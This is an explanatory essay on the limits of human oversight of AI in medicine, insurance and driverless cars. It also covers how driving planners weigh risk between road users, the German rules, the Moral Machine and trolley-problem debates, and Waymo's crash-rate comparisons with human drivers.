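A reviewer may also need to notice when a system that used to work begins to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. Over four rounds, the researchers cut the system's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero, and participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the system's, and those first answers did not get worse, so the system was leading people away from judgments they could make without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable.

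These participants had to do something in every case. A person on the loop may have nothing to do for hours, which makes it much harder to pay attention.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it would have been more than 100 metres away. The system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

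By then the car could not stop in time, and Uber's engineers had designed the system not to brake hard when braking would only make a crash less severe. They relied on the operator instead. They had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

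The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Investigators called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that occurs when a machine usually works without help. As a machine becomes more reliable, its operator has to step in less often and is less prepared when it fails.

Uber had made this more likely. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB found that Uber had not properly recognised the risk of complacency or supervised its operators effectively. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available again and rewrote its own software. It told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

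### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis with no one at the wheel can get advice from remote assistants, like the one in SAE International's example of the empty bag. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, uses such workers. When one of its cars is in a confusing situation, such as a half-closed street, it can send a question to a worker, who looks through its cameras. The worker can answer the question, tell the car which lane is closed or suggest a path. Waymo says that the worker does not drive the car and that the car's software can reject the suggestion. In February 2026 the company told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, so most of the cars had nobody watching them.

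These workers can influence a decision only if the car waits for their answer, which it can't do when it has to brake for a cyclist. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres every second. Someone already watching the video would need perhaps a second and a half to notice the danger and respond, during which the car would travel 20 metres, not counting any delay in the connection. A worker who first had to receive a request would respond far too late.

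Even for slow decisions, waiting for a person can cause harm. In December 2025, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars sent requests to confirm that it was safe to cross, and there were so many that a backlog built up. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people in these jobs often take the blame for systems they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its reputation, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

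The aftermath of the Tempe crash largely fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control, since she could have watched the road, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. But the NTSB also listed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's poor oversight as contributing factors, and neither the company nor the state faced a criminal penalty.

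Doctors could also be blamed for an AI's mistakes. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted a policy that a physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from using AI. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that the same policy accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how the AI reached its recommendation. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to take responsibility for the outcome, but that is fair only if doctors have a real chance to find the error.

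### Review that exists only on paper

Insurers have time for proper human review when deciding whether to pay for care, but they may not do it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had checked whether each test or treatment matched an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered common, low-cost procedures and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Patients could still be left with the bill, and some sued.

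In a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs say the company cut off payment too early for patients who needed nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. They say it relied on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care. They allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says the program guides its staff but does not make coverage decisions.

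The medical news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If so, staff had little practical freedom to disagree with the software. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let others go ahead, including breach of contract, because UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the software had replaced them.

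California has tried to prevent this by law. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case could hardly do that. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so regulators would need records of how reviewers work to tell whether an insurer complies. Credit applicants in some countries have a comparable right to human review, whose value depends on the same kind of evidence.

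### Ben Green's objection and the reply

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that most of them give people a task they do badly, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm, point to the official who checks its output and blame that official when something goes wrong. Without the promise of a reviewer, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or abandon it.

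Defenders of review reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, good information and the power to overrule the machine. Some evidence supports this, and it is strongest for information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult AI advice with errors planted in half the cases. Some physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers produced with three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice.

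The evidence on time is weaker. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed larger when they had to hurry. The reports about UnitedHealth suggest what can happen when reviewers lack power, but no experiment here has isolated its effect.

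People can also contribute without making the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups combining doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI alone because they made different mistakes. That benefit depends on people reaching their own judgment, which automation bias undermines if they see the AI's answer first.

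Green's proposal would still allow human review where reviewers do it well. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use is appropriate and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. A hospital could gather such evidence by adding cases with known errors to its doctors' review queue and counting how many they catch. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by occasionally inserting an image of a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag.

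## How should a driverless car weigh one person's risk against another's?

A driverless car's software developers have to decide beforehand how much weight to give each person's safety. They write these weights as numbers in some systems, but in others the weights result from the driving data and rewards used in training, which makes them much harder to find. The choice matters mostly in ordinary traffic, where moving half a metre to the left makes one person slightly safer and another slightly less safe.

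### How a planner chooses a path

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, with a van approaching in the other lane. A driving system with an explicit planner goes through five steps:

1. It detects the cyclist, the van and the kerb, and estimates how fast everything is moving.
2. It predicts where the cyclist and the van may go in the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, but might swerve around a pothole.
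3. It generates candidate paths, such as staying behind, passing close to the cyclist or passing close to the van.
4. It scores each path with a cost function, which adds up penalties for risk, delay and discomfort.
5. It picks the path with the lowest score, drives the first fraction of a second of it, and starts again.

The weights in the cost function are the system's priorities. Raising the penalty for delay makes the car overtake sooner, while raising the penalty for risk to cyclists makes it wait longer or leave more room. Anyone who can see the weights can work out how much delay they allow for a given reduction in a cyclist's risk, though approval rules determine who can see them.

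Good weights can't make up for an earlier failure to identify a pedestrian or generate a safe path. Uber's test car never correctly identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a higher penalty for hitting pedestrians might not have helped her.

Some planners use a strict ranking instead of weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes one that ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk to each in turn. If cyclists come first, the planner will add a large risk to the passenger to spare a cyclist a tiny one. With weights, engineers can limit how much risk the planner adds to the passenger for a given reduction in the cyclist's risk.

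In a system trained end to end, a single neural network takes in camera images and outputs a path. Engineers train it to imitate human drivers, to earn rewards in simulation, or both, so its priorities are implicit in the data and the reward rather than written as a list of penalties. If the drivers in the data passed cyclists closely, the network will tend to do the same, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, cites research showing that human drivers' willingness to give way to pedestrians varies with the pedestrians' age and race and with income. A car that copies those drivers may also discriminate. Vision-language-action models can state reasons for their choices, but those reasons reveal the models' priorities only if they accurately describe how the choices were made.

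### Putting a number on risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote the ethics of a planner out as formulas and published the code. They start from a standard definition:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

Harm runs from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The model estimates it from American crash records, using the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle between them and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 94% of the speed at which they were closing, and the car's by about 6%. The cyclist also has no protective bodywork, so the model estimates harm separately for people inside and outside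 vehicles.

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age, gender and property damage out of their harm estimate. They also chose not to settle whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

Once the planner has a risk for each person on each path, it combines them in a cost function. One term covers the total risk, a second covers the worst-off person, and a third covers inequality, measured by the differences between people's risks. A fourth term accounts for who is responsible for the danger.

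An invented example shows how the first three terms can rank two paths differently. Path A gives the cyclist a risk of 0.006 (for instance, a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6) and the passenger none. Path B gives each of them a risk of 0.004.

| | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.006 | 0.004 | |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.004 | |
| Total risk | 0.006 | 0.008 | A |
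| Risk to the worst-off person | 0.006 | 0.004 | B |
| Difference between the two | 0.006 | 0 | B |
| Total plus worst-off, with equal weights | 0.012 | 0.012 | Tie |

The planner picks path A if it only minimises total risk, and path B if it only protects the worst-off person. If it gives those two aims equal weight, the paths tie, and even a slight change to either weight breaks the tie. Adding any weight for equality would also break it, in favour of B.

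A technical detail can also change the car's choice. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users, so that this term doesn't grow just because more people are present. In the example, the averages are 0.003 for A and 0.004 for B. Adding the worst-off person's risk gives 0.009 for A and 0.008 for B, so the car now chooses B, although the two terms still have equal weights. Someone who wanted to know the car's priorities would therefore need the whole formula as well as the weights.

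Their worst-off term also differs from the one in the table. It measures the greatest harm anyone could suffer on a path, however improbable. They use it because a total of risks counts a likely bruise and an unlikely death as equal if probability times severity is the same for both. Alone, the term would give a one-in-a-million chance of death the same weight as a one-in-ten chance, so they add a parameter that reduces its influence.

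Finally, the planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every available path does. With a limit of 0.005 per person, it would reject path A before comparing any costs. The limit can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. If every available path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores delay and comfort and considers only risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a "selfish" planner that considered only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that did not calculate risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner exposed people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much lower risks than the selfish planner did, while the risk to the car and its passengers was only slightly higher.

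The simulated crashes were weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because harm to people outside the car was similar under it and the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in their risk estimates. They also left the responsibility term out of the tests because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They weighted the planner's principles equally only as an example, and think society should choose the real weights.

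### Speed and passing distance

A driverless car travelling between a lorry and a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave each. Moving away from the lorry protects the passenger but brings the car closer to the cyclist. Even staying in the middle distributes risk unequally, because the cyclist would suffer far more in a collision than the lorry driver. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that cars distribute risk like this throughout ordinary driving, whether or not anyone designed them to, and that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" does not avoid the question.

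Speed shifts risk between people in the same way. Suppose a cyclist falls 12 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 mph the car stops after about 10 metres. At 30 mph it is still travelling at about 23 mph when it reaches the cyclist. The passenger gets most of the benefit of the faster journey, and the cyclist bears most of the added risk.

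Human drivers make these choices by feel, and each driver affects few people, but a company's software applies one policy to every car in its fleet. If the fleet overtakes a million cyclists a day, a change in passing distance that adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision each time will cause about one more collision every ten days. Himmelreich argues that this scale makes everyday driving ethically important. A person told to "slow down near crossings" can also judge what that means on a given street, while engineers have to specify how much the car should slow down, how early and under what conditions.

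Considerations other than safety also matter. A car that brakes sharply at every crossing with a poor view protects some pedestrians but holds up traffic. Harder acceleration and braking increase noise and emissions. Companies could even let passengers pay to get through traffic faster, and Himmelreich questions whether this should be allowed. The law can also create a bad incentive. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants lose, so a company that wanted to limit its payouts would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully around richer people.

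The planner also has to measure risk from the right perspective. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises recent planners for calculating risk only from the automated car's perspective. The car's planner has access to its intended path, but a cyclist has to guess it and may move into the car's way as a result. In tests of a planner that could switch perspectives, the calculated risks generally differed between them, and the car drove more conservatively when its plans would be hard for others to predict.

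European advisers have treated the distribution of risk as a matter of fairness. Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, summarises the recommendations of an expert group he belonged to. The group wanted carmakers and regulators to reduce inequalities in vulnerability between road users, and to handle dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk. This counts in favour of path B over path A, because cyclists already face more danger than people in cars. In that recommendation, the group didn't specify how much extra total risk would be acceptable to reduce the inequality.

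### The case for minimising total harm

The simplest policy is to choose whatever causes the least harm overall. Its best defence is that everyone might agree to it in advance. If you had an equal chance of being the passenger or the cyclist in the example, your risk would be 0.003 on path A and 0.004 on path B, so you would want cars to minimise the total risk.

But people often know which side they will be on. Someone who cycles to work every day and never rides in a driverless car would repeatedly bear the risk of path A and get little in return. The argument works much better for policies that make everyone safer than for those that make most people safer at the expense of a recognisable group.

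A second problem is that most people care how harm comes about. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving several. If only total harm matters, the car must accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, because killing someone differs morally from failing to prevent deaths. A defender of minimising harm could reply that the crowd's lives matter just as much whatever we call the car's action, but a carmaker would need a very strong argument to program its cars to drive into people.

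### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing rules for such cases. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from two carmakers. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it.

The commission put prevention first and said that cars should drive defensively so that dilemmas don't arise. When harm is unavoidable, cars must protect people before property and animals. They must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. The best argument for this last rule is that it preserves equal standing. A person who knew that cars would hit them rather than someone younger could reasonably complain that the state had approved software that treated their life as worth less.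 The rule also has a practical advantage, since a car doesn't need to guess anyone's age from a camera image.

The commission's members could not fully agree on how much the number of people at risk should matter, and they recommended more research. The commission held that nobody may "offset" victims against one another, for instance by sacrificing one person to save several. It relied on a 2006 judgment about hijacked aircraft, in which Germany's constitutional court rejected the sacrifice of innocent people to save others. Yet it also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, which can harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest. It also thought it might be reasonable to save as many people as possible when several are already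 in immediate danger.

Setting a policy that exposes people to some risk is different from choosing a particular person to sacrifice. A policy of braking early may lower everyone's risk, even though it will eventually lead to a rear-end collision that hurts someone. Steering into a bystander to save three other people sacrifices that bystander for their benefit. The distinction is harder to maintain in software, because an engineer writes the rule for steering into the bystander years earlier, before anyone knows who the bystander will be.

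According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. But the act neither bans offsetting lives against each other nor requires cars to save the greater number, which Kirchmair considers a serious gap. He argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights gives states a duty to protect people, and that this duty might even justify programming cars to sacrifice a smaller number of people to save a larger number.

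Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out another gap in the act: it doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may take into account that one of two people is crossing the road illegally. Unlike age, jaywalking is something a person does, but a car that aimed at jaywalkers would impose a penalty that no court would impose.

A government decree of 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under the decree, a car that can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering other people must not protect those people less than its occupants. This rules out the selfish planner that Geisslinger and colleagues tested. It does not clearly rule out path A, since a planner could choose A to reduce the total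 risk without valuing the passenger more than the cyclist.

The commission also held that getting into a car does not give anyone a duty to die for others. A vehicle with no one inside avoids this conflict. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) quotes the delivery company Nuro as saying that its passengerless vehicles could put the safety of people outside above that of their contents.

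### What the public prefers

Another approach is to ask people what they want. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each player saw a driverless car about to crash and chose the better of two outcomes, one if it swerved and one if it stayed on course. The game varied factors such as the number of victims, their age and gender, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

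*The Moral Machine experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza, Kim and co-authors, analysed about 40 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. According to Robohub, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Most participants also preferred to spare law-abiding people over jaywalkers. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was weaker in the "eastern" cluster, which included many Asian countries. The differences correlated with countries' institutions and cultures.

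The democratic argument for using such results is that everyone who uses the roads has to live with these cars, so a few engineers or philosophers should not impose their own values. But of the three strongest preferences, the German act supports only the one for humans over animals. It leaves open the preference for greater numbers and forbids the preference for the young. Majority support for sparing the young does not answer an older person's complaint about unequal treatment, just as majority support for religious discrimination would not make it fair.

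The game's design also limits what its results can show. People chose to play, so they were not a representative sample of any country. They knew exactly who would die on each path, which a real car would not. The deaths in the game were also certain, so the results give little guidance on how much delay people would accept to reduce a cyclist's risk from one in a million to one in two million, which is much closer to the kind of trade-off a cost function has to handle.

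People's preferences also depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, but were less keen to buy one, especially when they pictured family members inside. They also disapproved of laws requiring such cars and said these laws would make them less likely to buy any driverless car.

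If each buyer prefers a car that prioritizes its passengers, companies have a reason to sell such cars, even though most people would rather everyone else drove cars that don't. A law could solve this problem, but if it discouraged people from buying cars that were safer overall, it could cause more deaths than it prevented. The surveys covered hypothetical purchases, so they can't show how large this effect would be. It may be smaller for robotaxis, because passengers choose a ride rather than a car and may never think about the car's crash policy.

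### Traffic law and the duty of care

A more conservative answer is that a driverless car should do what the law already expects of a careful driver. It should obey the traffic rules and meet its duty of care, the general legal obligation to take reasonable steps not to injure others. The rules are public, legislators have debated them, and people rely on one another to follow them. For example, a cyclist with a green light expects cross traffic to stop, not to calculate whether stopping is worthwhile.

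This approach also covers some dilemmas. If a pedestrian runs into the road and the car can't stop in time, it should brake as hard as it can, but not swerve into someone on the pavement who has done nothing wrong.

The responsibility term in Geisslinger and colleagues' cost function comes closest to this idea. The planner works out where each road user could lawfully go. If a collision could happen only because someone broke the rules, that person's risk counts for less in the total. Suppose the cyclist in the example has run a red light, and the planner counts only half of the cyclist's risk in the total. The total falls to 0.003 on path A and 0.006 on path B. Adding the worst-off person's risk as before gives 0.009 for A and 0.010 for B, which breaks the tie in favour of A, where the cyclist bears all the risk.

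The responsibility term can also favour cyclists. Because motor vehicles cause most of the danger on the roads, the planner gives the people in them a small share of responsibility even when they obey every rule. If the cyclist has done nothing wrong and the planner discounts the passenger's risk by a tenth, the sums become 0.012 for path A and 0.0116 for path B, so the car takes path B.

Reducing someone's protection because they broke a rule is hard to defend when the car has so little information about why they broke it. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who dashes into the road may be careless or may be running from an attacker. A small child may not understand the rule at all. Their planner always keeps the reduction below 100%, so it gives some weight to a rule-breaker's life. A careful human driver would normally do more, slowing down on seeing a child near the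 kerb before anyone had broken a rule.

The law also leaves many details open. It sets a maximum speed, but a careful driver often goes slower, and no number defines "reasonable" care. Engineers who want to comply still have to choose a probability at which the car slows down for a child who might run out. Following the law therefore rules out some cost functions but leaves more than one to choose from.

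### Are crash dilemmas a distraction?

Much of this debate grew out of the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a runaway tram heading for five people. The driver can only steer it onto another track, where there is one person. Most people think the driver may turn, but most also think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Foot, and later Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the problem, wanted to explain why the two cases seem different. As Kirchmair points out, they took the right answers for granted and did not intend the cases as a method for deciding what to do.

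Several writers think these cases have had too much attention in the debate about driverless cars. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, objects that they leave out uncertainty and rarely occur. Himmelreich doesn't accept rarity as a reason to ignore them, because with enough driving even rare events will happen, and the software will do something when they do.

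His own objection is that a real car could hardly ever be in a trolley case, which requires an unavoidable crash and a car with enough control to determine whom it hits. A car whose brakes and steering have failed lacks that control. A working car moving slowly may have it, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might be fatal, so the harms are not equal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably has too little time to steer anywhere useful.

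The comparison is even harder because it is uncertain whether a crash is coming, how many people are in the other vehicle and who will survive. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that, given the information available to the car and how tyres grip the road, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If that is right, there is little to decide in a sudden emergency. But the argument doesn't settle how fast the car should drive before the emergency, or how much room it should leave.

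Keeling replies that a case can be useful even if it never happens. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles take up no space, which isn't true of any real gas, but physicists use it because it shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. Trolley cases similarly leave out most of the detail to show whether a particular difference, such as that between killing and letting die, matters morally. If it matters in the simple case, it probably matters in real traffic too.

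Keeling makes a similar reply about uncertainty. To decide under risk, a planner needs to know how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Trolley cases can't help with the probabilities, but they can help people decide what to count as bad. Keeling accepts that nobody should program people's answers to these cases directly into a car, because a real car lacks the necessary information. He wants engineers, philosophers and others to use the answers when they discuss a design.

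Trolley cases leave out one of the values that matter most here, although Keeling is right that a case doesn't have to be realistic to reveal a value. On both path A and path B, everyone will probably get home unhurt, but on path A the cyclist can object to being the only one exposed to danger. We can't use a case in which we already know who will die to test how much that unfairness matters. Examples with small, uneven risks would be more useful to the people who set the weights.

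Companies seem to give trolley cases little attention. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* describes a 2021 review of manufacturers' reports that found no mention of the trolley problem, although several companies, including General Motors and Nvidia, discussed difficult "edge cases". Whoever solves an edge case still has to decide which people bear the remaining risk, even though the term makes it sound like an engineering problem.

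### An attempt to train ethics from human feedback

Engineers could train a car's software on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of choosing the weights themselves. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this with a small program that would take over from a car's normal software when braking could not prevent a crash. The program could keep the car on course or swerve left or right.

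They wrote 200 crash scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. They trained the program on 160 scenarios and kept the other 40 for testing. A rulebook assigned two answers to each scenario. The utilitarian answer was the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course.

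Two people with no training in ethics then judged which action in each pair was more ethical. A second program learned to predict their choices and turned them into a reward. This reward made up 70% of the training signal, and fixed safety rules made up the other 30%.

The program trained with human feedback gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers trained it directly on the fixed reward, without the feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the program had learned their preferences.

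The results support a weaker conclusion. Swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios, and the program trained on human feedback never chose it. A program that always swerved left would have scored about 50% on the full set. A moral preference for self-sacrifice or inaction would not obviously lead anyone to avoid swerving left but not right, so a fault in the learned reward is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers report that the reward program had overfitted to noise in the ratings. The 90.3% is also a peak during training, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

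The Kantian test showed even less about ethics, because the right answer was always to stay on course and a program could get full marks without using any information about the scenario. The researchers treat it only as a check that the training worked. They also acknowledge that two raters can't represent the public, and they didn't record how consistently people had applied the rulebook. The program never controlled a car, even in simulation. It chose between three actions using a list of how many pedestrians each one would hit.

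The experiment illustrates a risk of training priorities from feedback. Engineers tried to build a program that would minimise casualties, but training produced one that did something else. They could tell because they had a rulebook to compare it with. For speed and passing distance in ordinary traffic, someone would have to write down how the car ought to share out risk before anyone could check whether training had produced that behaviour.

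## How safe are driverless cars, and how is that measured?

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether the same is true of deaths. Most of Waymo's competitors don't publish the mileage needed to check their records. Crash rates measure the whole system, including the sensors, the planner and the remote assistants, so they can show that a car crashes less often, but not whether its cost function distributes the remaining risk fairly.

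### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's own researchers compare how many crashes the cars had on those miles with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
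|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo had about 182. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

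The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, almost half of its injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which someone drove into a Waymo waiting at a red light.

### How the human benchmark works

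Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Data on human drivers come mainly from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo's researchers make the two comparable in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because the miles of both cars are in the total.
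3. They raise the injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

Even without the third step, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. In October 2025, a routing error sent one of its cars onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, and the car stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an SUV pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so this rule would exclude the crash.

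### What outside researchers accept and dispute

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved several companies' automated vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of cases. Those included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 81% below the human rate.

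The two analyses also provide a check on each other. In Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark before correcting for unreported crashes is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, the same as the human rate IIHS found. The two are also very close in Los Angeles. But in San Francisco, Waymo's uncorrected benchmark is about 4.6 and the IIHS rate is 1.27, probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but using the IIHS rate with the same correction for unreported crashes would reduce Waymo's advantage in San Francisco from 90% to about 64%.

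IIHS had too little data to settle some questions. It found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the margin of error ran from 62% lower to almost four times higher. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times as many miles and show a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects the main objections. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said outsiders lacked the raw data. A reply to Liu on the blog Really Duck Soup (2026) points out that Waymo must report every serious incident and that anyone can download the reports. This addresses the complaint about crash counts, but the reports are not the controlled experiments Liu wants. Companies also write the crash descriptions themselves.

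Liu also objected that Waymo's cars mostly use streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark partly addresses this. But 48% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the two groups were probably still driving on different kinds of roads.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. A car without passengers has fewer people in it to injure, and it drives miles that a private motorist wouldn't. If each mile with a passenger requires another mile without one, the rate doubles from 0.67 to 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles, which is still 64% below the human benchmark.

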